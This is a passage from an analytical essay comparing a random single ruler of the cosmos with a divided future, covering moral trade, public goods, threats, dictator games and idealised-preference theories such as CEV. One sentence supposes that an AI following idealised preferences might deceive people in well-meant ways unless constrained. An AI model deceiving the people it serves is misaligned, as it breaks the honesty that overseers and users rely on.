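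The split avoids the gamble, but it guarantees that a tenth of the galaxies go horribly wrong, whereas the lottery has a 90% chance that none do. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for a single galaxy of horrors may therefore prefer the lottery. Whether splitting is safer depends on how much worse a small region of horror makes a mostly good cosmos.

### Diminishing returns

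If each person's project instead yields the square root of its share of the cosmos, value is no longer proportional to resources. A ruler with everything produces $\sqrt{1} = 1$. If 100 people have a hundredth each, every project yields $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, and together they produce 10. The split is worth ten times as much as the lottery, so the lottery's loss is 90%.

More generally, if a share $s$ yields $s^a$, then $n$ equal shares yield $n \times (1/n)^a = n^{1-a}$ in total, and the loss is $1 - n^{a-1}$. With billions of people, the loss can be large even if returns diminish only slightly.

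| Exponent $a$ | Loss with 100 people | Loss with 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

These figures depend on returns diminishing separately for each person. That is reasonable if value consists in how well each person's life goes, because the millionth mansion does little for its owner. Returns might instead diminish for each *kind* of project, because a second galaxy of gardens adds less than the first, whoever plants it. In that case, if the 100 people have only ten different projects, with ten people to each, the split produces $10 \times \sqrt{1/10} \approx 3.2$ instead of 10. A ruler who likes variety could also produce 3.2 by running all ten projects herself.

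Returns could also increase. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain is proportional to the square of its size. With all the matter $M$ in the reachable universe, this agent could build a brain worth $M^2$, but half of it would only be enough for one worth $M^2/4$. A 50% chance of everything is worth $M^2/2$ on average, so the agent prefers that gamble to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

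### Trading with people who want something else

The other assumption was that people have no effect on each other. If they can make deals, they may do much better than under an equal split. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to poverty charities if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value more.

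Even opponents can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to donate $1,000, she to a campaign against gun control and he to a campaign for it. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Suppose each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Then each thinks the two opposed donations together are worth $500 to their own cause. Each would still prefer the deal, which sends $2,000 to Oxfam, if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their cause.

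MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the idea to galaxies in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. In their example, people with common-sense ideas about a good society get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies.

Suppose Ann is the utilitarian and values each of 100 galaxies at 1, while Ben values the Milky Way at 95 and the other 99 galaxies at 5 in total. Each gets 50 if they split every galaxy in half, and each expects 50 if they toss a coin for everything. But if Ben takes the whole Milky Way and Ann takes the rest, Ben gets 95 and Ann gets 99. The coin toss therefore loses $1 - 100/194$, or about 48%, of the combined value. An unusually considerate winner could avoid this loss, since Ann would give up only 1 of her 100 points by leaving Ben the Milky Way.

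A deal has to leave both parties better off than they would be without it. Ord describes two people who plan to spend a Sunday afternoon working separately on their own good causes. They would achieve more together, but each would slightly rather work alone on their own cause than help with the other's. Both may then do better, by their own standards, if they toss a coin to decide which cause to work on together. So picking one person at random to decide can be a sensible bargain. But Ord notes that side payments usually do better. For example, the two could work on one cause, and its supporter could redirect some of her donations to the other person's charity. Someone who has already won the whole cosmos in a lottery has no need to make such payments.

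How much people gain from trade depends on how well one plan can satisfy them all. Tomasik's example is a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, each expects 50 points out of 100. But the ecologists might care most about large animals and the diversity of species, so the welfarists could remove mainly the creatures that the ecologists would miss least. If this compromise is worth 60 points to each side, competing for everything instead loses a sixth of the value.

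People with similar values may have less to trade with each other than people whose values differ. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but of different deities, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship honours both deities. By contrast, somebody who cares only about bliss and somebody who cares mostly about wisdom might both be happy with a society of beings who are blissful and wise.

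Trade also requires trust. Ord points out that Victoria has to trust that Paul won't eat meat in secret and that he wasn't going to become a vegetarian anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and bargaining very easy. Distance would still be a problem. Tomasik estimates that each round of consulting every part of our local supercluster of galaxies would take 110 million years, and it isn't clear who would check that distant regions keep their promises. He concludes that the easiest time to divide the cosmos is before anyone sets off.

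### Things that everyone values a little

If two people each start with half the resources and both want as much as possible, trade can at most double what each gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that much larger gains are possible when many people share a minor wish. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each person would most like to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about. But everyone also values a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, wherever it is, a thousandth as much. Acting alone, each person fills their galaxy with simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If they all agree to build civilisations instead, each person gets $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$ units.

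In the lottery, the winner fills a million galaxies with copies of herself. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a value of 1,000,000, so the lottery is worth 1 to each person on average. That is the same as an equal split without coordination, but 99.9% less than an equal split in which people coordinate.

Flourishing civilisations are a moral public good here, because many people want them to exist for moral reasons but no one wants them enough to provide them alone. *Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020) uses the example of nobles and peasants. Suppose a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant than about himself. Giving away a dollar is then worth only a cent to the noble. But if a tax makes a thousand nobles give a dollar each, each noble loses one dollar and gets a result he values at ten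 dollars.

The nobles need the tax because each would prefer the others to pay. According to Forethought, voluntary contracts are surprisingly bad at preventing this free-riding, even with advanced technology, and a person could alter their own mind to stop valuing the public good. So a million people who each own a galaxy but can't act collectively may do no better than one ruler.

The number of people matters too. In Forethought's worked example, ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each values a dollar spent on their own simulations five billion times as much as a dollar spent on civilisations. If everybody contributes, each dollar a person gives up buys ten billion dollars' worth of civilisations, so everyone gains, and $99 trillion goes to civilisations. With only four billion people, everyone would lose by contributing, and civilisations would get nothing. A single ruler in this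 example spends $400 on ordinary comforts and the rest on simulations of herself.

These results depend on people's preferences. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods, as some models of present-day behaviour assume, making those goods cheaper doesn't change how much they spend on them. Forethought adds that with some other preferences, dividing resources more widely can reduce spending on shared goods. People can also share bad preferences. If a million people all had a slight taste for cruelty, coordination would produce a lot more of it.

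Forethought also describes how a lone ruler might end up funding shared goods. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many other beings who reason much as she does, too far away for her to affect. On one theory of rational choice, she should treat her decision as evidence of theirs. If she builds civilisations, she can expect the others to build them too, so she may get far more of what she wants than her own galaxies could provide. But this requires her to accept the theory and act on it, which many people wouldn't do.

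### When only a few people have the right aims

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to hold the right moral view (for an anti-realist, the evaluator's idealised values) and act on it. But they think a minority may be enough if it includes at least about one person in a million. In *Convergence and Compromise*, they argue that trade between this minority and everyone else is the most likely way for humanity to reach a future with most of the possible value.

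Suppose one person in a thousand has the right aims, and everybody else's projects are worthless by that standard. A ruler chosen at random then has a 0.1% chance of having the right aims. How this compares with dividing resources among everyone depends on what those aims are.

If what is valuable requires little, or only things that others will readily provide, the few who care about it can buy nearly all of it. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, most people may not care how digital minds fare, but if treating them well costs little, the minority who do care can pay for it. The divided world then gets close to full value while the lottery gets 0.1%, so the loss from using the lottery is about 99.9%.

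If the few want as much of the cosmos as possible, and everyone else also has unlimited ambitions that conflict with theirs, there is nothing to trade. The few get 0.1% of the galaxies in the divided world and a 0.1% chance of getting everything in the lottery, so the two are tied again.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few people today have wishes on a cosmic scale, and that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. They guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people who want ever more resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist and everyone else sells their distant galaxies for something closer to home, altruists could end up with about 1% of the cosmos. The lottery still gives altruists only a 0.1% chance of ruling, so if the other rulers produce nothing of value, it loses about 90% of the expected value that trade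 would achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this advantage could disappear if wealth or reflection gives many more people cosmic ambitions.

Their argument also depends on institutions that let minorities trade. A majority that merely dislikes some activity could ban it everywhere, even if the minority would have given up almost anything to keep it. Concentrated power is another obstacle, because the fewer people have a say, the less likely it is that any of them holds the right view. A single ruler would already own everything, so anyone else who held the right view would have nothing to offer her.

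### Threats

If people can make deals, they can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that Bob will probably wish Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. If people with the right aims are less willing to make threats, they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

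The future can lose far more value if people carry out their threats. In the same essay's example, people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can. If a bad galaxy is as bad as a good one is good, the total value falls from 100% to $99\% - 1\% = 98\%$. But if bad galaxies count a hundred times as much, the total is $99\% - 100\% = -1\%$, which is worse than an empty universe.

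MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think trade is promising for a wide range of moral views if people can prevent such threats, and for far fewer if they can't. Without threats, only views that always want more resources do badly. If threats are possible, views that give much more weight to bad things than to good ones do badly too. Laws against extortion could help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all parties would accept a law that blocks every harmful threat, or that it would last.

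Ord discusses a milder version of the problem, in which somebody who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would stop offering to pay if they came to believe that such offers make things worse. This reply works for the vegetarian's offers, but refusing to pay is much harder when the other party can torture a galaxy full of animals.

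A ruler who owns everything has no reason to threaten anyone, and no one can threaten her. For an evaluator who gives great weight to suffering, this advantage of the one-person future could outweigh all the gains from trade.

### Does abundance settle most conflicts?

Little of this may matter, because people mostly want things for their own lives and a cosmos is more than big enough to provide them. If Ann wants a quiet life and Ben an exciting one, each can have what they want. One commenter made this argument in the discussion of *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, a post that urges people not to lock in any group's moral opinions.

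The argument seems right for wishes like these. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, about twelve for each person alive, and there are many other galaxies. Even a selfish ruler would provide everyone with a good life if she cared about other people slightly more than about her last few stars.

Most of the cosmos would then still be left over. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why such abundance might make people more altruistic. Satisfying self-interested wants usually has steeply diminishing returns, while the returns to doing good diminish slowly or not at all. As people get richer, even a weak wish to do good will therefore eventually outweigh a strong self-interested want. For example, if a person's utility is $\sqrt{x} + 0.001y$, where $x$ is what she spends on herself and $y$ is what she spends on others, she stops spending on herself when $1/(2\sqrt{x}) = 0.001$, or $x = 250{,}000$.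 She spends everything beyond that on others.

But the same arithmetic favours *any* insatiable desire, however weak it is. Somebody might want ever more blissful copies of herself, more shrines to her own image, or a larger art collection than her rival's. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite evidence from today's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. As a share of their spending, the figure might be between 20% and 50%. But there is little sign that people with far more money than they need give most of it away.

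When resources are abundant, settling conflicts over people's own lives takes only a small share of them, but this doesn't determine what happens to the remaining galaxies. If a good future mainly means good lives for the people who already exist, very little of its value is lost under a random ruler who is even slightly kind. But if value keeps growing with the number of happy beings, nearly all of it depends on what she does with those galaxies.

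### How much people share when they don't have to

Economists measure generosity towards strangers with the dictator game, in which one participant receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to another, who has no say. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. Dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally, and 5% gave all of it away.

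If returns diminish, sharing at this rate would greatly reduce the loss. In the square-root example, a ruler who keeps everything produces a value of 1, while an equal split among 100 people produces 10. Suppose that 36% of rulers keep everything and the rest give away 44%, shared equally among the other 99 people, so that the average gift is 28%. Each generous ruler then produces $\sqrt{0.56} + \sqrt{0.44 \times 99} \approx 7.3$. The average over all rulers is about 5.1, so the loss falls from 90% to 49%. Giving away just 1% would nearly double the total, because the first small gifts add the most value.

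However, the experiments are a weak guide to how people would use unlimited power, because the sums are usually small and participants know that researchers are studying them. In some experiments, giving fell by about half when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Generosity also depends on whether people can take as well as give, and someone who controls the cosmos can always take. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, re-analysed Engel's data and found that dictators give significantly less when they can also take money from the other participant.

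On the other hand, a participant who gives away half of ten dollars loses five dollars she could have spent, whereas a ruler might not miss a million galaxies. The ruler could therefore be far more generous than any participant. But the recipient in the game can spend the money on anything, and a ruler may be less willing to give galaxies to people whose plans for them she hates.

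## How one person's preferences are idealised

Idealising a ruler's preferences means letting her learn and think before anyone acts on her wishes. If she hates other people's plans because she misunderstands them, this should clear up the misunderstanding. But there are many ways to learn and think, and different ones may lead the same person to different wishes.

### What goes in and what changes

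Yudkowsky treats the process as a prediction. We would start with a detailed model of the person's mind, add knowledge to it, simulate a year of thinking, and work out what she would want after growing up for another fifty years. She wouldn't have to go through any of this herself.

The model contains her mistakes as well as her wishes, so the next step is to separate them. One simple method, from a comment on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, is to keep what she ultimately values, replace her beliefs with more accurate ones, and run the model again. If she reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it's water, then in the corrected model she still wants water but doesn't reach for the glass.

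*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains why idealising preferences would work better for some machines than for people. If a robot had "maximise paperclips" written in one place in its code, we could make it much smarter without changing that line. But a person's beliefs, habits and wishes are tangled together, and nothing inside her is labelled as her ultimate values, so new knowledge can change what she wants for its own sake as well as how she tries to get it.

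Arbital lists three improvements that Yudkowsky would make to a person: more facts, more arguments, and more self-knowledge and self-control. Somebody who wants revenge on a rival family might stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. In an example from *Normative extrapolated volition*, a person campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes she does it out of goodness. If she saw a printout of her emotions, she would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change her mind.

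Making a person's preferences consistent is more contentious. Suppose she prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits all three preferences, so she has to drop at least one. Arbital suggests several ways to resolve this. We could see which pizza she picks when offered all three, measure which she enjoys most, or predict what she would ask for if she knew her preferences were circular. These methods may select different pizzas, and if the options were possible futures, the choice of method would determine what happens to the galaxies.

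The result also depends on the mind we start with. The lottery draws from everyone alive, so it might pick a baby. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult, and that the plan for turning babies into adults lies in their genes and their parents' intentions. If we extrapolated only what is in the baby's mind, we might get a vastly more powerful baby. To get an adult, we would have to add something the baby doesn't want.

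### Full information and better advisers

Philosophers idealised preferences to work out what is good for a person, because people often want things that are bad for them. They did this long before anyone proposed giving the results to an AI.

Richard Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, proposed a test for individual desires. The person thinks repeatedly and vividly about the relevant facts, at moments when they could affect what she wants, without praise, blame or pressure from anyone else. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he called a desire rational if it would survive it. Somebody who has hated dogs since one bit her in childhood might lose the hatred after repeatedly picturing how rarely dogs bite. The test uses only facts available in the person's own time, so she needn't be omniscient. It has no separate check for cruelty, so a cruel desire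 that would survive the process also counts as rational.

In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) separated the idealised person, who gives advice, from the actual person, who needs it. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

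Separating the two Lonnies matters because they need different things. The informed Lonnie doesn't need a doctor, but he would want the actual Lonnie to see one. Similarly, an informed ruler might know how to run a galaxy well and still advise her actual self to stay out of it, because her actual self would run it badly. So "what she would want if she knew everything" can mean either what the informed ruler would do with the galaxies or what she would tell the actual ruler to do with them.

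In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith also relied on advice, but he required more of the adviser, who is the person's own fully rational self. This adviser has every relevant true belief and no false ones. She also looks for general principles that would justify and unify her particular desires, drops desires that don't fit, and may acquire new ones. Smith borrowed the example of a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were calm and rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But if he walks over in his present mood, he may lose control, so his rational self would advise him to leave.

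On Brandt's account, a hateful person would lose her hatred only if exposure to the facts gradually removed it. Smith also requires her desires to be consistent, so on his account she could lose her hatred because it conflicts with her more general wish that nobody should suffer without good reason. But if she hates one group for its customs, and another group turns out to have the same customs, she could also become more consistent by hating both.

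Smith has since argued, in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), that the idea of rational agency supports two moral principles that have to be weighed against each other. One is similar to a rule about how to treat people, and the other to a rule about producing good outcomes. If such principles bind every agent, a ruler's idealised preferences would depend less on who she was before idealisation.

These theories reached the literature on AI partly through a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. They survey psychological evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommend ideal preference theories as a promising basis for a machine's goals.

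### Spread, muddle and distance

Unlike the philosophers, Yudkowsky plans for the process to go wrong. He names three quantities that determine how far to trust a prediction about what someone would want, though he calls them makeshift.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the result of the extrapolation is. If the most anyone can say is that there is a 30% chance you will want a banana tomorrow, your extrapolated wishes about bananas have some spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Your wishes are muddled if you wouldn't want the banana once you had it but would complain if you didn't get it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, the result would seem obvious, but only after a long education. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

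Yudkowsky's hardest example is about Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, and his stated reason is an excuse. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's idealised wishes, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation.

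The result depends on Fred's wish to hate less. If a man is proud of his hatred and hopes to become better at it, there is no such reason for the process to remove it. Yudkowsky thinks most people want to be kinder, but says this is only an intuition and worthless as evidence. The wish to be a better person can also increase spread, because somebody who hasn't decided what kind of person to become may be unpredictable on thousands of other questions.

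Yudkowsky doesn't say exactly where the extrapolation should stop, but he suggests that greater distance and spread should weaken positive instructions faster than warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If a mind is too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should shut down safely instead of guessing. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop everything.

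These precautions give other people some control over how one person's wishes turn out. *Position* (2026) proposes going further by requiring AI to be honest and lawful whatever idealised people want. If idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people unless it was under these constraints. Applied to a single ruler, such limits could prevent some terrible futures, but part of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the limits rather than to the ruler's idealised preferences.

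### Can one adviser understand every life?

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no adviser could have the information these theories require. To say which of two lives would be better for Ann, the adviser has to know what living each one is like, and reading a description isn't enough.

Suppose the adviser lives the lives one after another. If she has already spent years at a royal court, she can't find out what village life is like for somebody who has never known anything else. We could erase her memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end. But then she would have to combine the memories of many people who each saw the world differently, and there may be no single right way to do that. Sobel also worried that an adviser with such powers might see Ann's ordinary life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude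 that Ann would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) added that experience depends on character. A shy person and an outgoing person experience a noisy party differently, so the adviser would need both temperaments to appreciate it fully. Nobody can have every temperament at once, and a being that somehow did might have no recognisable personality, in which case it is unclear why Ann should care what it recommends.

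These objections are even more serious for wishes about the far future, because Ann's adviser might have to compare civilisations full of minds unlike any that have ever lived. Still, many comparisons don't require complete understanding. For example, the adviser can advise against a thousand years of torture without having lived through it.

A common reply is to lower the standard, as Brandt did when he limited the facts to those available in the person's time. Sobel himself later defended idealisation, arguing that information directs a person's attitude at the thing itself rather than at a false picture of it. That is a good reason to tell Ann what the two lives involve, but not obviously a reason to give her a new temperament. Dorsey, who also defends idealisation, argues that both sides have overlooked the very different roles it can play in a theory of what is good for a person.

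The pseudonymous LessWrong contributor crazy88, who co-wrote *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, offers another reply to the objections. The philosophical theories define a person's good as whatever the ideal adviser would choose, so they have a problem if no such adviser is possible. Yudkowsky's proposal needs only a method for *finding out* what to do, and an imperfect method can still be useful. At least some versions might escape the objections by using Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which delegates for different points of view negotiate and vote. A shy Ann and an outgoing Ann could each have seats, and neither would have to understand every life.

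But a parliament needs rules for seats, votes and deals, so one person's idealised preferences are now an aggregate too, with all the earlier problems of combining different people's preferences. If shy Ann and outgoing Ann would each get 1 from their favourite future, 0 from the other's and 0.9 from a compromise, the compromise would give them 1.8 in total. Letting a randomly drawn delegate choose the future would give them only 1, losing 44% of the available value ($1 - 1/1.8 \approx 0.44$).

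### Who chooses the process?

The usual conditions for idealising a person are clear thinking, full information, enough time and no pressure. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have or act on). Somebody has to choose them before the process can start. Yudkowsky wants this choice to follow the person's own wishes, so that the process uses only those desires and traits that she would want it to use.

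Carlsmith doubts that this or any other answer identifies a single authoritative process. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after idealisation. On this view, there is no separate truth about value for the process to discover, so we can't choose a process for its accuracy.

Full information is a less neutral choice than it seems, because a being who knew everything would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants a world of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, and can't explain why, except that the appeal is a bit like that of happiness. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and this version of him insists that the puppies would be a terrible mistake. On this view, there may be no fact about whether it has discovered something wonderful or lost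 its way.

Complete knowledge also doesn't determine how to balance one value against another. If Ann knows everything about pleasure and freedom, she still has to decide how much freedom to give up for pleasure. We could require her to decide with empathy, or in a calm mood, but each requirement is another value judgement.

Letting Ann's present attitudes select the process has two problems. She may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to want. It would also put her present opinions about reflection beyond criticism, although people do revise such opinions when they see where a method leads. Suppose Ann, an altruist, learns that a certain novel turns almost all its readers into egoists, though it contains no lies or mistakes in logic. If asked whether her idealised self should have read it, she would say no before reading it and yes afterwards.

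Asking her idealised self to choose the process instead is circular, because we need a process to determine who that self is. We could require that the person a process produces approve of it, but this test is too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed into loving only paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. We could let ten copies of Ann think for a thousand years and have another ten review each step for just as long, but we could just as well choose a hundred copies or a billion years. Carlsmith compares this to a contest to name the largest number. In another essay, Carlsmith asks in what sort of inquiry the truth could be defined as whatever the inquiry concludes.

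He thinks reflection has some use. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so their disagreements are limited. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whose advice we can weigh and reject. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about AI that helps people flourish, also avoids assuming that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

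In the one-person future, there has to be a single set of preferences to act on. If Carlsmith is right, an estimate of the loss with idealised preferences has to specify the idealisation process. Two writers could estimate losses of 20% and 60% and both be correct, because they had different processes in mind.

### The same lessons in a different order

Even after we choose what to add to a person, the order in which we add it may affect what they end up wanting. A reader who replied to Habryka's essay about Putin gave the example of Hitler gaining perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, and also complete control over his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he may realise that the Jews didn't cause the things he blamed on them, and drop his hatred. If the control comes first, he may make his convictions permanent before he learns anything, because he worries that learning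 will weaken them.

We can write this down with two numbers. Let $h$ be 1 if the ruler hates the group and 0 if he doesn't, and let $l$ be 1 if he has locked his values and 0 if he hasn't. He starts at $(h,l) = (1,0)$. Learning the facts, $F$, removes the hatred only if it isn't locked. Gaining control, $C$, leads him to lock whatever he feels at the time. Then

$$C(F(1,0)) = C(0,0) = (0,1) \qquad \text{but} \qquad F(C(1,0)) = F(1,1) = (1,1)$$

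He ends up with the same knowledge and control in both cases, but in one he loses his hatred for good and in the other he keeps it forever.

The ruler with locked values can know that the group did him no harm, but he no longer lets this affect how he feels. The difference doesn't come from bad reasoning about evidence, because somebody who updates perfectly on two pieces of evidence reaches the same beliefs in either order.

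One objection is that locking the hatred would be a mistake by the ruler's own standards. If he hates the group only because he thinks it is dangerous, he really wants safety, and permanently hating harmless people doesn't make him safer. A ruler with an excellent adviser would presumably ask whether the group is dangerous before permanently altering his mind. The objection is strong if the hatred rests entirely on a factual mistake. It is weaker if he also enjoys feeling superior, or if loyalty to his creed matters to him for its own sake. A devout person might lock her faith out of the same kind of loyalty, to make sure she never abandons it.

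Requiring that facts come first may not be enough, because a prejudiced person may twist the facts to fit the prejudice. We might have to improve his reasoning before he learns anything, and that already means changing his mind. Another option is to make every change temporary. The ruler tries it, returns to his old self, and then decides from a record of the trial whether to make it permanent. Short trials would catch sudden disasters early. But a person can also become monstrous through thousands of small changes that each look reasonable, and only long trials would reveal that.

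Asking the ruler at the end doesn't help either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which is about how AI systems change their users' preferences, includes a test that limits how dissatisfied a person can be with the whole path, judged by the preferences she has at the end. A ruler who lost his hatred would pass because he would be glad that he learned the facts first, and a ruler who locked it would also pass because he would be glad that he locked it in time.

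Some people expect order to matter much less. In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant defends Nate Soares's claim that good reflection should lead to the same region whatever path it takes, and that this region doesn't involve a dictator for life or one flag across the universe. If so, a ruler who locks in his hatred has interrupted his reflection, and we shouldn't treat the result as his idealised preferences. But then the process has to forbid a change he wants to make to himself, so it no longer lets him choose the method.

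Yudkowsky proposes instead that the process should follow every branch and report the spread of answers, so it wouldn't have to pick one order and present the result as the ruler's only possible answer. This is clearly better than following a single branch, but the proposal doesn't specify what to do when the branches lead to different answers.

Suppose the ruler would create a future worth 0.8 if he learned the facts first, and −2 if he gained control first. If these two orders have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the average value is $0.8p - 2(1-p)$. This is −0.6 when the orders are equally likely, and positive only when $p$ is more than about 71%. The probabilities depend on which orders we allow and how much weight we give each. Facts about the ruler don't settle those choices, and we won't have observed frequencies to estimate the probabilities from.

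The same problem affects the whole lottery. If $V_{ib}$ is the value of the future that person $i$ would choose in branch $b$, and $p_{ib}$ is the weight of that branch, then

$$E[V_{\text{one}}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_b p_{ib}V_{ib}$$

The lottery sets the $1/n$ but not the $p_{ib}$. This doesn't matter if a person's branches are about equally good. For example, someone who learns to like beer may be glad she did, but she would have missed nothing by never trying it. It matters a great deal if some branches are hateful, and how many people have such branches is a separate question.

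Yudkowsky would act where the branches agree and, where they don't, leave options open for people to decide later instead of averaging the branches. Both versions of the ruler might want an end to disease, so that could go ahead. But if the ruler himself later decides what happens to the group he hates, its fate will depend on the order in which he happens to learn things in real life. If the process protects the group in the meantime, it overrides one branch in favour of the other. That would fit Yudkowsky's view that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, but the spread alone doesn't justify protecting the group.

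### How much of the person to keep

Idealising a person's preferences also requires describing them at some level of detail. If Ann wants monuments to herself, a fully detailed description of her wish might be that she wants marble statues of herself on every planet, facing east. More abstractly, she wants people to remember her, and more abstractly still, she wants the esteem of others, which almost everyone wants. Extrapolating from the most detailed description might produce galaxies of statues, while extrapolating from the most abstract might produce a society in which everyone has friends who admire them.

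If idealisation keeps only what human minds have in common, it hardly matters whose preferences we start with, because the result is the same for everyone. Some readers interpret Yudkowsky's original proposal in roughly this way, as an attempt to find a decision procedure that all humans share and improve it by its own standards. He does describe a detailed model of each individual mind, but he also suggests an idealised generic human as a fallback if extrapolating actual people turns out badly.

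The distance model from earlier shows how quickly the loss can fall. Suppose everyone's exact ideal future is available, and the process moves every person's ideal towards a common centre, so that only a fraction $k$ of the original differences remains. The average distance to the best compromise, $c^*$, then shrinks in proportion to $k$. The loss is at most $c^*/(B - c^*)$, where $B$ is the distance at which a future is as bad as an empty universe. If $c^*$ starts at half of $B$, this bound is 100% when all the differences remain. It falls to about 5% when a tenth of them remain, because $c^*$ is then $0.05B$, and there is no loss when none remain.

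An idealisation process that makes everybody identical removes the loss trivially. The formula compares one idealised person with the aggregate of everyone's idealised preferences, so the two futures would be the same, whether wonderful or dreadful. The actual Ann could object that the result has nothing to do with her.

What human minds have in common may also be too little to determine a future. People everywhere care about their families and their groups, but which groups they care about and what those groups believe differ from person to person. Some of what people share is unpleasant, since anger and the desire for status are at least as widespread as a liking for fairness.

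*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal, and says that people instead have the "thick and particularistic morality" of their own cultures. If that is right, an idealisation process that removes culture also removes most of what people care about. Keeping culture preserves what they care about, but then it again matters which person is picked at random.

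## Whether different people's idealised values converge

How much the draw matters after reflection depends on how similar reflection makes people's values. The lottery's loss was about $1 - v/c$, where $v$ is the average value of a random person's favourite future to everybody else, and $c$ is the average value of the best compromise. Both are measured on a scale where each person's own favourite future is worth 1. If reflection leads everyone to the same values, they all have the same favourite, so $v$ and $c$ are both 1 and the lottery loses nothing.

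Reflection could also drive people apart. Suppose most people now want a pleasant world plus some private extra, such as monuments or temples. They value a stranger's ideal at 0.6 and the best compromise at 0.9, so the loss is a third. After a thousand years of thought, they have split into thousands of creeds, with some people believing that only bliss matters and others that only worship does. If they now value a stranger's ideal at 0.09 and the best compromise still at 0.9, the loss has risen to 90%. But if compromises have also become harder to find, and the best one is worth only 0.135 to them, the loss returns to a third, even though people now get far less of what they want from either future.

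In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. If so, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future. A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are looking for a desire for the good as such, whatever it turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she thinks that is best. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she doesn't have this motivation.

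The lottery needs people only to agree, not to be right, since a shared mistake would spoil both futures equally.

### Reasons to expect agreement

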